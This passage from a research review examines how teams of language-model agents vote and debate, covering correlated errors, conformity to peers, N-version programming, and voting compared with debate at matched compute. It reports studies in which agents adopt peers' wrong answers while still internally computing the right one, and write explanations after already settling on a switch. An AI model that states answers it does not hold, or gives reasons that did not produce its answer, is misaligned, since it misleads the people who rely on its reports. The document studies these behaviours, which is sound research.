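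*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that the votes of a panel of nine language models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) found that, after a long debate, three agents' votes were equivalent to little more than one independent vote.

The correlation can also be negative, which means that the agents tend to fail on different questions. Designers of mixed teams aim for the ideal case, in which no two agents are ever wrong together. For example, if three agents are each wrong on a separate 30% of the questions, the majority is always right. The correlation is then −0.43, and the formula gives the three agents an effective size of 21 independent agents.

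The effective number measures how much information the vote contains, not how accurate it is. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a formula for estimating accuracy from the effective number, assuming that the count of correct votes follows a bell curve. For a very large team with a correlation of 0.5, and so two effective voters, the formula predicts that the majority will be right 73% of the time. But if the correlation arises because the agents all share one answer on half the questions and answer the rest independently, the majority will be right 85% of the time, because it gets almost all of the independent half right. In other cases, the formula's estimate can be much too high.

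### When most agents hold the same false belief

Suppose agents answer each yes/no question independently. They are right 90% of the time on 60% of the questions but only 40% of the time on the rest, perhaps because their training text often repeats a misconception. A single agent still averages 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 70%, but adding voters now has a different effect.

| Number of voters | Right on ordinary questions | Right on misleading questions | Right overall |
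|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 72.4% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 72.2% |
| 11 | almost 100% | 24.7% | 69.8% |
| 101 | almost 100% | about 2% | about 61% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 60% |

Three voters do slightly better than one, eleven do slightly worse, and a very large vote gets only the ordinary questions right. Voting corrects occasional mistakes, but when most agents lean towards the wrong answer, adding voters makes that answer more likely to win.

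The correlation in this example is only 0.29, so a very large team has 3.5 effective voters. That is more than the two in the large team with shared answers, yet this team is right only 60% of the time instead of 85%. The accuracy of a large team's vote depends on how many questions most agents get wrong, which cannot be determined from a single correlation.

A more realistic model lets difficulty vary smoothly from question to question. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the limit on a very large vote's accuracy when each model's answer depends partly on a hidden factor that all the models share. At 70% individual accuracy and a correlation of 0.5 between the models' hidden scores, the vote's accuracy levels off at about 77%. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a similar model to the votes of 28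 language models on four tasks, and the fitted model could predict losses on questions not used in the fitting. Such limits therefore probably apply to real committees, although the figure depends on the task.

A correlation between agents also doesn't prove that they influenced each other, since the agents in the table are correlated but never communicate. To separate influence from the difficulty of the question, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes running the same debate several times on each question. If agents in the same run are right and wrong together more often than agents from different runs, the difference must be due to their contact.

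### Why disagreement is not enough

If shared errors are the problem, it is tempting to choose members who disagree as much as possible. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an equation that shows what this can and cannot achieve. They studied groups of neural networks that each predict a number, and whose predictions are then averaged:

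squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − disagreement

Disagreement means the average squared difference between the members' estimates and the team's average. The proof writes each member's error as the difference between its estimate and the team's average, plus the error of that average. Squaring this sum and averaging over the members eliminates the cross term, because differences from an average add up to zero.

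Suppose the true value is 100 and two agents estimate 90 and 120. Their squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. Each estimate is 15 away from the team's average of 105, so their disagreement, measured as the average squared distance from 105, is 225. Subtracting 225 from 250 leaves 25, which is the squared error of the team's average.

At a given level of individual error, more disagreement always reduces the team's error. But individual error seldom stays the same when a team changes its members. If two agents that estimate 80 and 130 replace the original pair, the disagreement rises from 225 to 625, but the average squared error also rises, from 250 to 650, and the team's answer is still 105. With estimates of 80 and 140, the team would do worse than the original pair. Teams are tempted to aim for disagreement partly because they can measure it without knowing the right answers,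 which they would need to measure individual error.

The equation applies only to averages of numbers, but votes involve a similar trade-off. Suppose one agent is right 70% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, all independently. Their majority vote is right 69.6% of the time, slightly less than the best agent alone. Three copies of the best agent that give the same answer on half the questions, and answer independently on the rest, reach 74.2%. To match them, the two weaker agents would need to be right about 65% of the time. A mixed team can therefore match the copies with somewhat weaker members, but in this example even complete independence makes up for a gap of only about five percentage points.

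### When discussion starts to do harm

So far the agents have only voted. In a discussion they also change their answers, and some of those changes are for the worse. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models one round with two rates: the share of wrong agents that switch to the right answer, and the share of right agents that switch to a wrong one. If both rates stay constant, a round lowers the agents' average accuracy whenever that accuracy is already above

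corrected / (corrected + misled)

Suppose a round corrects 30% of wrong agents and misleads 10% of right ones. The threshold is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 75%. A group that starts at 60% gains 12 points (30% of the 40% that are wrong) and loses 6, so it rises to 66%. A group that starts at 80% gains 6 points and loses 8, so it falls to 78%. Further rounds bring both groups closer to 75%. The better group gets worse even though a wrong agent is three times as likely to change its mind as a right one, because it starts with four times as many right agents as wrong ones. A checker that blocked half of the harmful switches and none of the helpful ones would raise the threshold to about 86%.

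The threshold applies to the average agent's accuracy. The team's vote improves only if discussion corrects enough errors to make up for the agents' lost independence, so a team can do worse even while its average agent improves. Three independent agents at 70% are below the threshold, so a round of discussion at these rates raises their average accuracy to 72%. If they all end up agreeing, the team's answer is right 72% of the time, whereas a vote before the discussion would have been right 78.4% of the time. In the simplest case, where agents just copy a randomly chosen peer, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that the average does not change and the vote becomes only as accurate as a single agent.

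The assumption of constant rates is also questionable, since an agent may be more likely to switch when more of its peers disagree with it. If the chance of switching to an answer is proportional to the share of peers who hold it, there is no accuracy threshold, and discussion improves accuracy as long as agents switch more readily to right answers than to wrong ones. If the chance rises with the square of that share, discussion amplifies majorities. With the same rates of 30% and 10%, groups above 25% accuracy would improve and groups below it would get worse, so strong groups would benefit most.

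Experiments can distinguish these possibilities by recording how often agents switch answers depending on how many of their peers are right. But using a threshold calculated from a debate to explain the same debate is circular, because the threshold lies above the starting accuracy exactly when accuracy went up, whatever the cause. Even agents that answer again at random, without seeing their peers' answers, produce a threshold equal to their average accuracy. A proper test needs a comparison group that answers again without contact with peers.

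When all agents receive the same question and documents, they also have no private facts to exchange, unlike the students who held private information about airline pilots. Any gain from discussion must come from further thought, and using the same computation to generate separate answers might work just as well.

### Programs that fail together

Engineers faced the problem of shared errors long before language models. In N-version programming, several programmers write the same program separately, and a computer runs every version and uses the majority output. Supporters assumed that the versions would fail independently, so two would be very unlikely to fail on the same input.

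*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 test cases, so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

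The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates from each program's failure rate that, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on about 127 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, far too many for chance, and on two of them eight programs failed.

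Programs from the two universities had faults in common, so the difference between the universities did not account for the pattern. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not in a computer's rounded arithmetic. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two orders. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They did not think the specification was to blame.

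The experiment covered one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, so Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting might be less reliable than theory predicted. Supporters of the method still objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the work.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used five agent systems with 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and had each model write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

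Ron and colleagues tried every possible team of three programs and found that voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a team. These averages overstate the benefit for a typical program, since 27 of the 48 never failed and one very bad program accounted for more than half of all individual failures. The other two members can easily outvote a program like that, but voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three share. Many of the agents had made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

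## What happens to errors when agents read each other's answers?

Agents that read each other's answers can both correct mistakes and spread them. To see which effect is larger, Batra and colleagues compared debating agents with agents that reconsidered their answers just as often without seeing the others' answers. They used three small open-weight models, each with roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B-it.

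### Debating or reconsidering alone

A third of the 2,400 questions test knowledge and reasoning, a third moral judgment, and a third whether the model refuses harmful requests and fulfils harmless ones. Of the 2,400, 1,700 have a reference answer, including "Are bats blind?" The rest, such as whether a school should separate pupils by ability, have none, so they can only show whether agents influence each other.

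Three copies of one model answered separately and then debated for three rounds. In the control condition, called reflection, the copies went through the same rounds without the others' answers in their prompts.

| Measure after three rounds | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: debate minus first vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Wrong unanimity: debate minus reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |
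| Effective independent voters, reflection | 1.31 | 1.62 | 1.27 |
| Effective independent voters, debate | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |

In Batra and colleagues' study, debate made the teams slightly more accurate than a vote on their first answers, though Llama's gain could be chance. Compared with reconsidering alone, debate clearly helped only Llama, and that was because reconsidering alone had made Llama worse. The vote used only three answers while the debate used twelve, and the study did not test a vote on twelve separate answers.

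The clearer effect was on wrong unanimity, the share of questions on which all members give the same wrong answer. After the debate, the Qwen team was wrong on 10.8% of the questions, including 9.8% on which all three agents agreed on the wrong answer. A developer who sends split decisions to a human to check would catch only about one in eleven of the team's wrong answers, because the rest came with no dissent.

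Copies of one model share most of their errors even without contact, so the effective number of independent voters was already low before debate. The loss of independence through debate is easier to see on questions that the agents initially disagreed about. Batra and colleagues ran a subset of 600 questions for twelve rounds. On the disputed questions with a reference answer, three debating agents ended up equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, depending on the model, while three reflecting agents were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10. Between 94% and 99% of the initially divided debating teams became unanimous, compared with about 36% of the reflecting teams.

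When a team began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous within three rounds, it adopted the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. Unanimous wrong answers most often arose this way, when the dissenting agent joined a mistaken majority. It was less common for one mistaken agent to persuade two correct ones. When the unanimous answer was wrong, a vote before the discussion would usually have been wrong too, but it would have kept the dissenting answer on record.

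*M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for debates between agents, reports a similar breakdown of 100 failed debates, which its researchers sorted by hand. They attributed 65 to agents reinforcing each other's wrong assumptions. In another 17, the right answer came up during the debate but the final selection missed it. That leaves at most 18 in which a correct agent gave in to a wrong consensus, and some of those deteriorated into repetition. Transcripts can't show whether the agents in the 65 debates would have made the same mistake alone, and a sample of failures can't be used to estimate how often debate succeeds.

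### Changing the answer before giving reasons

In a debate transcript, an agent that changes its answer usually explains why. Batra and colleagues tested whether the explanation came before the decision. They took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, returned to the point after it had read its peers' messages but before it had written anything, and forced it to choose an option immediately. If the forced choice matched the new answer, the agent didn't need its written reasoning to reach that answer.

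When Qwen agents changed their answer during debate, the forced choice matched the new answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when they changed it during reflection. The figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma. When agents kept their answer, the forced choice matched it 97% to 99% of the time, so the test does not itself cause agents to switch.

Two further checks on Qwen replaced the agent's reasoning with other text before the forced choice. Neutral filler of the same length left the gap between debate and reflection intact. Reasoning about an unrelated question reduced the gap from 43 points to under 5, mainly because the match rate in reflection rose to 48%. That result is hard to interpret, and the basic comparison is more informative.

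In roughly half to two-thirds of the changes, the model could already produce its choice before it wrote the explanation. Such an explanation is not evidence that the agent checked its peer's work. The other changes were not yet settled at that point, so the reasoning may well have affected them.

Agents respond to their peers' reasoning as well as to how many peers give each answer. Batra and colleagues showed agents either the peers' final answers alone or the peers' reasoning with the final line removed. Reasoning accounted for 69% of the combined influence of the two on Qwen and 60% on Gemma. These figures may overstate the effect of the arguments, since a worked solution often reveals its answer before the last line.

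### Correct agents with mistaken peers

In a free debate, researchers can't choose what an agent's peers will say. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* solved this by scripting the peers' answers in its benchmark, BenchForm, which contains 3,299 multiple-choice questions on logic and language. The model under test first answered each question alone. It then saw six other agents all give the same answer, either right or wrong, and answered again after them.

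| Model | Right answers lost when peers were wrong | Wrong answers repaired when peers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 56.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 61.1% | 70.9% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 35.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.3% | 32.3% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 29.0% |

Qwen2-7B almost always copied its peers' answers, whether they were right or wrong. The larger models kept more of their right answers. For every model except Llama3.1-8B, the share of wrong answers corrected was larger than the share of right answers lost. This is evidence for discussion, although a model that is usually right can still lose more right answers than it gains.

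Peers' past answers also affected how agents responded to them. When peers had answered correctly in five earlier discussions and then gave a wrong answer, five models (the largest from each of five series, including GPT-4o) got wrong an average of 31.3% of the questions they answered correctly alone, up from 23.5% without the history. When the peers had been wrong five times and then gave the right answer, the share was 47.2%. The models probably rejected correct answers because of who gave them, which is the opposite of conformity but makes their answers just as dependent on their peers.

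These peers were unanimous and gave no reasons, and the models date from 2024. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) studied real debates among GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They had all ten possible teams of three debate 100 questions from each of three tests for two rounds, and repeated this with five random seeds. They compared the majority answer after debate with a vote on the first answers.

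On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, all ten teams became less accurate, by 0.8 to 8 points. On MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, seven became less accurate, including a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents that fell from 40% to 28%. But on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, six of the ten improved, including a team of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llama agents that rose from 88.4% to 92.8%. Several of the smaller differences, in both directions, are within the margin of error.

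Results are probably better in arithmetic partly because an agent can check a peer's calculation step by step. There is much less to check in CommonsenseQA. One of its questions asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options include "wearing out", "falling apart" and "disintegrating". An agent that switches from the reference answer to one of the others counts as misled, even though its new answer is not absurd.

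Across these debates, Wynn and colleagues counted more changes from right to wrong answers than from wrong to right. Agents were most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. The count depends on how many agents were right at the start, so it does not show that wrong arguments persuade better than right ones. The study also had no control group in which agents had no contact with each other.

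Debate can also correct more team answers than it spoils. This must have happened with Qwen and Gemma in the debates that Batra and colleagues ran, because accuracy rose. With Llama, accuracy rose from 73.9% to 78.1% on the safety questions but fell from 75.7% to 71.6% on the knowledge questions.

### What remains of the original answer

An agent that switches to a wrong answer may have been persuaded or may only be repeating what the others wrote, and asking it does not settle which. The BenchForm study asked two models about answers that had changed to match the group's or had otherwise gone wrong. Llama3-70B acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B did so in 7 of 260.

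In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked inside the models, using questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name Madrid as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model must first identify the country as Spain. After the model answered correctly on its own, three scripted peers all said "Rome". None of the agents mentioned Spain, so a trace of "Spain" inside a model that switched to "Rome" had to come from the model's own processing.

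Ni and Zou looked for such traces with the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal state at a given layer into the words the model is disposed to produce. They checked how often the original country or city was among the top 100 words, out of a vocabulary of more than 128,000, and subtracted the rate for an unrelated country or city.

In agents that gave in, the difference was 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 24 for Gemma-4-E4B-it, 22 for Qwen3.6-27B and only 3 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Ni and Zou then hid the agent's earlier answer, in case the model was working backwards from "Madrid". With that answer hidden, the trace was clear in all four models, at 25 to 43 points.

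This shows that an agent can still work out the premise of the right answer while it states the wrong one. It doesn't show that the agent still holds its original view, and Ni and Zou say that their measurement is not evidence of belief. The question about the Sagrada Familia is still in the prompt, and a model that reads it may compute "Spain" without using the result.

They therefore tested whether the trace could still affect the answer by strengthening the original country or city in the model's internal state. At the most effective strength, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated country or city. The difference was smaller for Qwen3.6-27B (19% against 9%), and there was no effect in Gemma or Llama. These tests were exploratory, and the evidence that a suppressed answer remains usable comes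 from the two Qwen models, more from the smaller one.

The absence of a trace does not prove that an agent was persuaded either. When a coordinator ordered the agents to state a particular answer, the trace almost vanished in three of the four models, although nobody had argued for any answer. Ni and Zou also could not use the hidden traces to make the vote more accurate. In free debates among three copies of each model, they inferred each agent's answer from its internal state and counted the inferred answers. In the first round after the agents read each other's answers, this count was no more accurate than a count of the stated answers for any model. It was more accurate only in the later rounds with Qwen3.6-27B, when many agents had switched to answers that none of their peers had given.

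### Larger groups

Most of these experiments used three agents. Flint and colleagues varied the number of agents in their coordination game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, and both gain points if the words match or lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and the game continues with new pairs until the whole group uses the same word. All agents in a group run on the same model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or QwQ-32B.

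To simulate thousands of agents with less compute, Flint and colleagues measured each model's probability of choosing each word after every possible history, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. Running the language models directly gave closely matching results.

A single GPT-4o agent has no initial preference between the words "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs, groups of ten in 72.0%, groups of a hundred in 98.1%, and groups of a thousand in practically all. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group. As groups grow, chance averages out, and even a slight asymmetry in how agents respond to their past encounters reliably decides the outcome.

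Interaction can also strengthen an existing preference or reverse it. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tend to settle on "gay". For "her" and "his", the four models start with nearly the same tendencies, but groups converge on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two. The group size at which the outcome becomes certain ranges from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

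This is evidence that agents influence each other, not that they make factual errors, but it shows that testing one agent or a team of three can miss a bias that appears in a larger group. Voting in a larger group also amplifies a leaning that the members already share, but here a bias can arise when neutral agents interact.

### What a remedy would have to change

The simplest change is to save each agent's answer before that agent reads the others' answers. This keeps a record of disagreement that the discussion is likely to erase and lets a developer check whether the final answer improves on the first vote.

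Changing how agents respond to what they read is harder. A useful remedy has to increase resistance without reducing receptivity. Resistance is how often an agent keeps a correct answer when its peers are wrong, and receptivity is how often it accepts a correct answer from peers after making an error itself. An agent that never changed its answer would have perfect resistance, but it couldn't use the discussion to correct its own errors.

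Prompts that ask agents to think independently tend to make them less likely to accept both wrong and right answers from peers. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* replaced the standard "helpful assistant" instruction with personas of independent thinkers. For Llama3-70B, the share of initially right answers that stayed right both when peers had previously been reliable and when they had not rose from 28.6% to 40.0%. But Llama3-70B and Qwen2-72B also accepted fewer correct answers from their peers. Asking Llama3-70B to double-check worked better, raising the same share to 68.5%. For Qwen2-72B, the same request increased the share of right answers lost when previously reliable peers were wrong, from 30.5% to 45.0%.

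Wynn and colleagues used a prompt that promised agents a payoff for each correct answer and told them to maximize it. This did not significantly reduce the number of right answers that agents abandoned, and in many cases the number went up. The agents probably lacked a reliable way to tell which answer was right, rather than a reason to be right.

The information agents see may matter more than the instructions in their prompt. When Ni and Zou hid Qwen3.5-4B's own earlier answer, it adopted its peers' answer on 89% of questions, up from 8% when its own was visible. Hiding the answer had the opposite effect on Llama, whose rate fell from 90% to 71%. Batra and colleagues found that agents also give extra weight to text simply because the prompt presents it as their own. Labelling a peer's response as the agent's earlier answer, without changing the wording, multiplied the odds in favour of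 that response's answer by between two and four. Showing agents their earlier answers can therefore help them keep wrong answers as well as right ones.

Agents could also be told how accurate their peers have been. In all three of Batra and colleagues' models, a stated track record influenced the agent more than a stated position such as "tenured professor", and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Accurate records could therefore help agents correct their answers. But in the BenchForm results, agents also copied errors from reliable peers and rejected correct answers from unreliable ones.

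All of this evidence comes from short questions and small or older models, so it can't show how readily frontier agents give in to each other when they work together for hours. None of these changes would help much when most of the team is wrong before the discussion starts, as in many of the failures above. In that case, the team needs new evidence or a member that doesn't make the same mistake.

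## Is it better to keep agents apart and count votes?

Independent voting is like having several people analyse a problem separately. It protects agents from each other's mistakes, but it also stops them from learning from each other.

### What a fair comparison requires

A fair test gives debate and voting the same amount of compute, because a debate may beat a single answer just by producing several answers to choose from, which voting also does.

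Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of separate answers that cost as much as a debate. It measures cost in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Suppose K agents each answer T times, counting the first answer, and read their peers' latest answers before each revision. Let r be the answer's share of the tokens in a single call, with the prompt making up the rest. The debate then costs as much as

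KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate answers. The first term covers the answers the agents write, and the second covers the peers' answers they read. If answers are as long as the prompt, r is 0.5. Three agents that each revise once then cost as much as 6 + 3 = 9 separate answers, and five agents that revise twice cost as much as 15 + 20 = 35.

If a vote does as well as a debate that uses more tokens, the extra ones were not needed. But if the debate does better, the extra tokens may be the reason, so the result doesn't show that debating itself helped.

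### Debate against a vote on the first answers

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a model answer each question separately and then debate it. They compared the majority answer after the debate with the majority among the first answers. Voting on the first answers requires a third as many answers as a debate in which each copy revises twice. They tested two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, on seven tests of arithmetic, knowledge, logic, common sense and judging which of two replies people prefer.

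Across the 14 combinations of model and test, a single agent was right 67.0% of the time on average, the vote 74.7%, and the debate with two revisions 71.5%. Debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single agent but about three points lower than the vote, so a researcher who compared it only with a single agent would have reported a gain and missed that debating made the team less accurate.

Nearly all of that loss came from the two arithmetic tests. On the other five tests, voting and debate had nearly the same average accuracy. Voting suits arithmetic because separate agents tend to make different mistakes, so their wrong answers rarely match. On simple calculations, a single Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, and a vote of five agents was right 99% of the time. When the team debated instead, it was right 76% of the time after two rounds and 67% after three.

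Wynn and colleagues, by contrast, found that debate made six of their ten teams better at school arithmetic. Most of those teams combined weaker and stronger agents, so the weaker ones could read a stronger agent's working. The teams also had only three members, so their votes had fewer answers to outweigh a mistake than a larger team's would.

Choi and colleagues also ran smaller checks in other settings. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, voting and the best debate scored within half a point of each other on two tests. When the Qwen agents were given different personas, such as a doctor and a programmer, voting still did clearly better on school arithmetic, scoring 93.7% against 89.0% for the best debate. On medical questions, the best debate led by less than two points but used more computation.

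### Why debate might leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and chooses an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the agent looks at every agent's answer, including its own, and adds one to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. If three of their five answers are right, which is the average, the weights become 6 + 3 = 9 and 4 + 2 = 6, and the chance of a right answer stays at 9/15, or 60%. If four are right, the chance rises to 67%, and if only two are right, it falls to 53%. Over many debates, these rises and falls cancel out. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always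 equals its current value.

Debate in this model therefore leaves the average agent's accuracy unchanged. But a lucky or unlucky round moves all the agents in the same direction, so a vote taken before the debate should be more accurate than one taken afterwards.

The result depends on the model's assumptions. In the main version, all agents start with the same weights and read all the answers, and each answer counts equally regardless of the reasoning given for it. This rules out the possibility that a sound argument will persuade more agents than a faulty one, which is what advocates of debate hope for. The model shows what happens if agents only count answers, but it doesn't test whether agents actually behave this way.

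To support the model, Choi and colleagues report that individual agents' average accuracy stayed roughly level from round to round. But the model does not explain Qwen's results on simple calculations. If agents only counted answers, the team's accuracy should not have fallen much below a single agent's 81%, yet it fell to 67%. The longer prompts may have distracted the agents.

Under the model, debate should also improve if agents are more likely to keep right answers than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tried a version in which an agent that gives the right answer keeps it for the rest of the debate. With five rounds, this raised Qwen's average from about 71% to 83%, compared with 77% for voting. But this version needs the answer key, which would also let separate agents keep trying until one of them was right.

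Two practical versions use the majority answer in place of the answer key. In one, agents that agree with the majority keep their answer. In the other, each agent adopts the majority answer with 30% probability. Both raised Qwen's average to about 76% after two rounds, still slightly below a vote with no debate.

### Nine studies re-examined

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi checked whether other published results depend on the same choice of baseline. The audit covers nine studies, including the one by Choi and colleagues, and 516 configurations. Each configuration is one multi-agent system running on one model and one test.

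| What the multi-agent system was compared with | Comparisons | Mean difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from one agent | 358 | −3.2 points |
| Several separate answers, combined | 360 | −5.1 points |
| A system without communication, with one resource matched or capped | 114 | −1.2 points |

On average, the multi-agent systems did worse than even a single answer from one agent, but half of those comparisons come from one study. When the five studies that used this baseline are weighted equally, the difference is only about one point.

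In studies that reported both a single answer and a combination of separate answers as baselines, the multi-agent system beat the single answer in 123 comparisons. In 53 of these, it did not beat the combined answers. Only 15 of those 53 leads over the single answer were clearly larger than chance, so many of the apparent gains may never have been real.

Only two studies matched or capped a resource in their comparisons. In one, teams and single agents were about equally accurate when they used the same number of thinking tokens. The mean difference was −0.7 points, or +0.2 without the configurations in which a single agent refines its own work step by step.

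Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical tests of claims about multi-agent systems, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi warns that the averages do not describe the whole literature. The audit supports the claim that a weak baseline can create an apparent gain more strongly than the claim that communication usually does harm.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran an experiment with five copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. After three rounds of debate, the copies were right on 56.7% of the questions and had used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 separate answers was right on 58.1% and used about 14,000 tokens per question. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but a large advantage for debate is unlikely.

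Debate had a much clearer effect on wrong unanimity, which was 16.4% after the debate and 2.4% among five separate answers.

The experiment also included a placebo, in which each peer message came from a discussion of a different question. Accuracy with these irrelevant messages was 55.0%, only 1.7 points lower than in the real debate. Most of what the agents achieved in later rounds therefore did not depend on what their peers wrote about the question.

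### When messages carry new information

All the agents in these debates receive the same question and documents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that their messages then cannot contain any information about the answer that the prompt does not. In the notation of information theory, let Y be the right answer, S the material that all agents share, X₁ to X_K the evidence that each agent holds privately, and H the full record of the discussion. Then

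if I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S) = 0, then I(Y; H | S) = 0

The first expression means that the private evidence adds nothing about the answer for someone who already has the shared material. The second means that the discussion adds nothing either, because the agents produce their messages from the shared material, their private evidence and random choices, and random choices carry no information about the answer.

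This proof assumes an ideal reader who draws every possible conclusion from the prompt. A real model can still benefit from a peer's solution, and the proof does not show whether debate or voting works better for the same number of tokens.

If agents hold different evidence, a vote cannot combine it. In an extreme case, three agents each hold a random digit, 0 or 1, and have to say whether the sum is odd. Knowing one or two of the digits doesn't help, so each agent has to guess. If they guess at random, the majority will be right only half the time, however often they vote. If they honestly tell each other their digits, they can all work out the answer after one round of messages.

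The hidden-profile experiments showed that human groups often fail to combine what their members know. *Assessing Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent LLMs via Hidden Profile Tasks* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gave hidden-profile problems to agents. In one problem, four agents play community leaders who must choose where to send villagers in a disaster. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a mudslide has blocked the road to North Hill, although people can still walk there.

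Each agent also has one fact of its own. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that the truck has reported a fire blocking all traffic. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the villagers should walk to North Hill.

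Li and colleagues ran three versions of this problem with GPT-4.1. Before any discussion, 1.1% of the agents chose the right place. After 15 rounds, 20.0% did. Discussion therefore improved on voting, which would almost always have chosen wrongly, but single agents given all the facts were right 43.3% of the time without any discussion. Teams also did worse than fully informed single agents with the five other models tested, and the teams did about as well as human groups.

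Discussion also helped when every agent had all the facts, raising accuracy from 43.3% to 68.9%. This is one of the stronger results in favour of letting agents communicate, although Li and colleagues did not test whether separate agents would have improved as much with the same amount of computation.

### Why agents fail to pool what they know

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with divided evidence helps explain these failures. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B had to choose among four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further criteria that favoured the right one.

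| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |
| Guessing | 25.0% |
| Debate with messages from other questions | 24.8% |
| Debate | 18.2% |
| Vote among five agents | 7.7% |
| Vote among 30 answers | 1.0% |

Debate did better than voting, and adding voters made the vote worse, as theory predicts when most voters lean the wrong way. But the debating agents still did worse than guessing. They seldom shared what they knew, and between them they mentioned all their private criteria on only 6% of the questions.

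The agents also strengthened each other's first impression. In the first round, 79% of the answers named the wrong candidate that the shared criteria favoured. When all four peers also named that candidate, an agent abandoned it only 4% of the time, compared with 63% when the messages came from other questions. The irrelevant messages improved accuracy because they led the agents to answer more or less at random instead of staying with the wrong candidate.

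A smaller trial with DeepSeek-R1 14B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, showed an even wider gap. The model answered all 50 questions correctly when it had all the evidence and none correctly when the evidence was divided. About 94% of its text was private reasoning, so the other agents could not read most of what it had worked out.

In the study by Li and colleagues, agents prompted to cooperate tended to seek agreement instead of information. The agents also did not know that their facts differed, whereas the human participants in the airline experiment did. An operator who knows that the agents have different facts can tell them, so the results may understate what agent teams could do.

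The simplest solution is to avoid dividing the evidence. One agent with all the criteria used 777 tokens per question, while the debate used about 23,600 and was usually wrong. If the material is too long for one prompt, or some of it has to stay private, agents could report their facts before any of them states a preference.

### Tasks with tools and many steps

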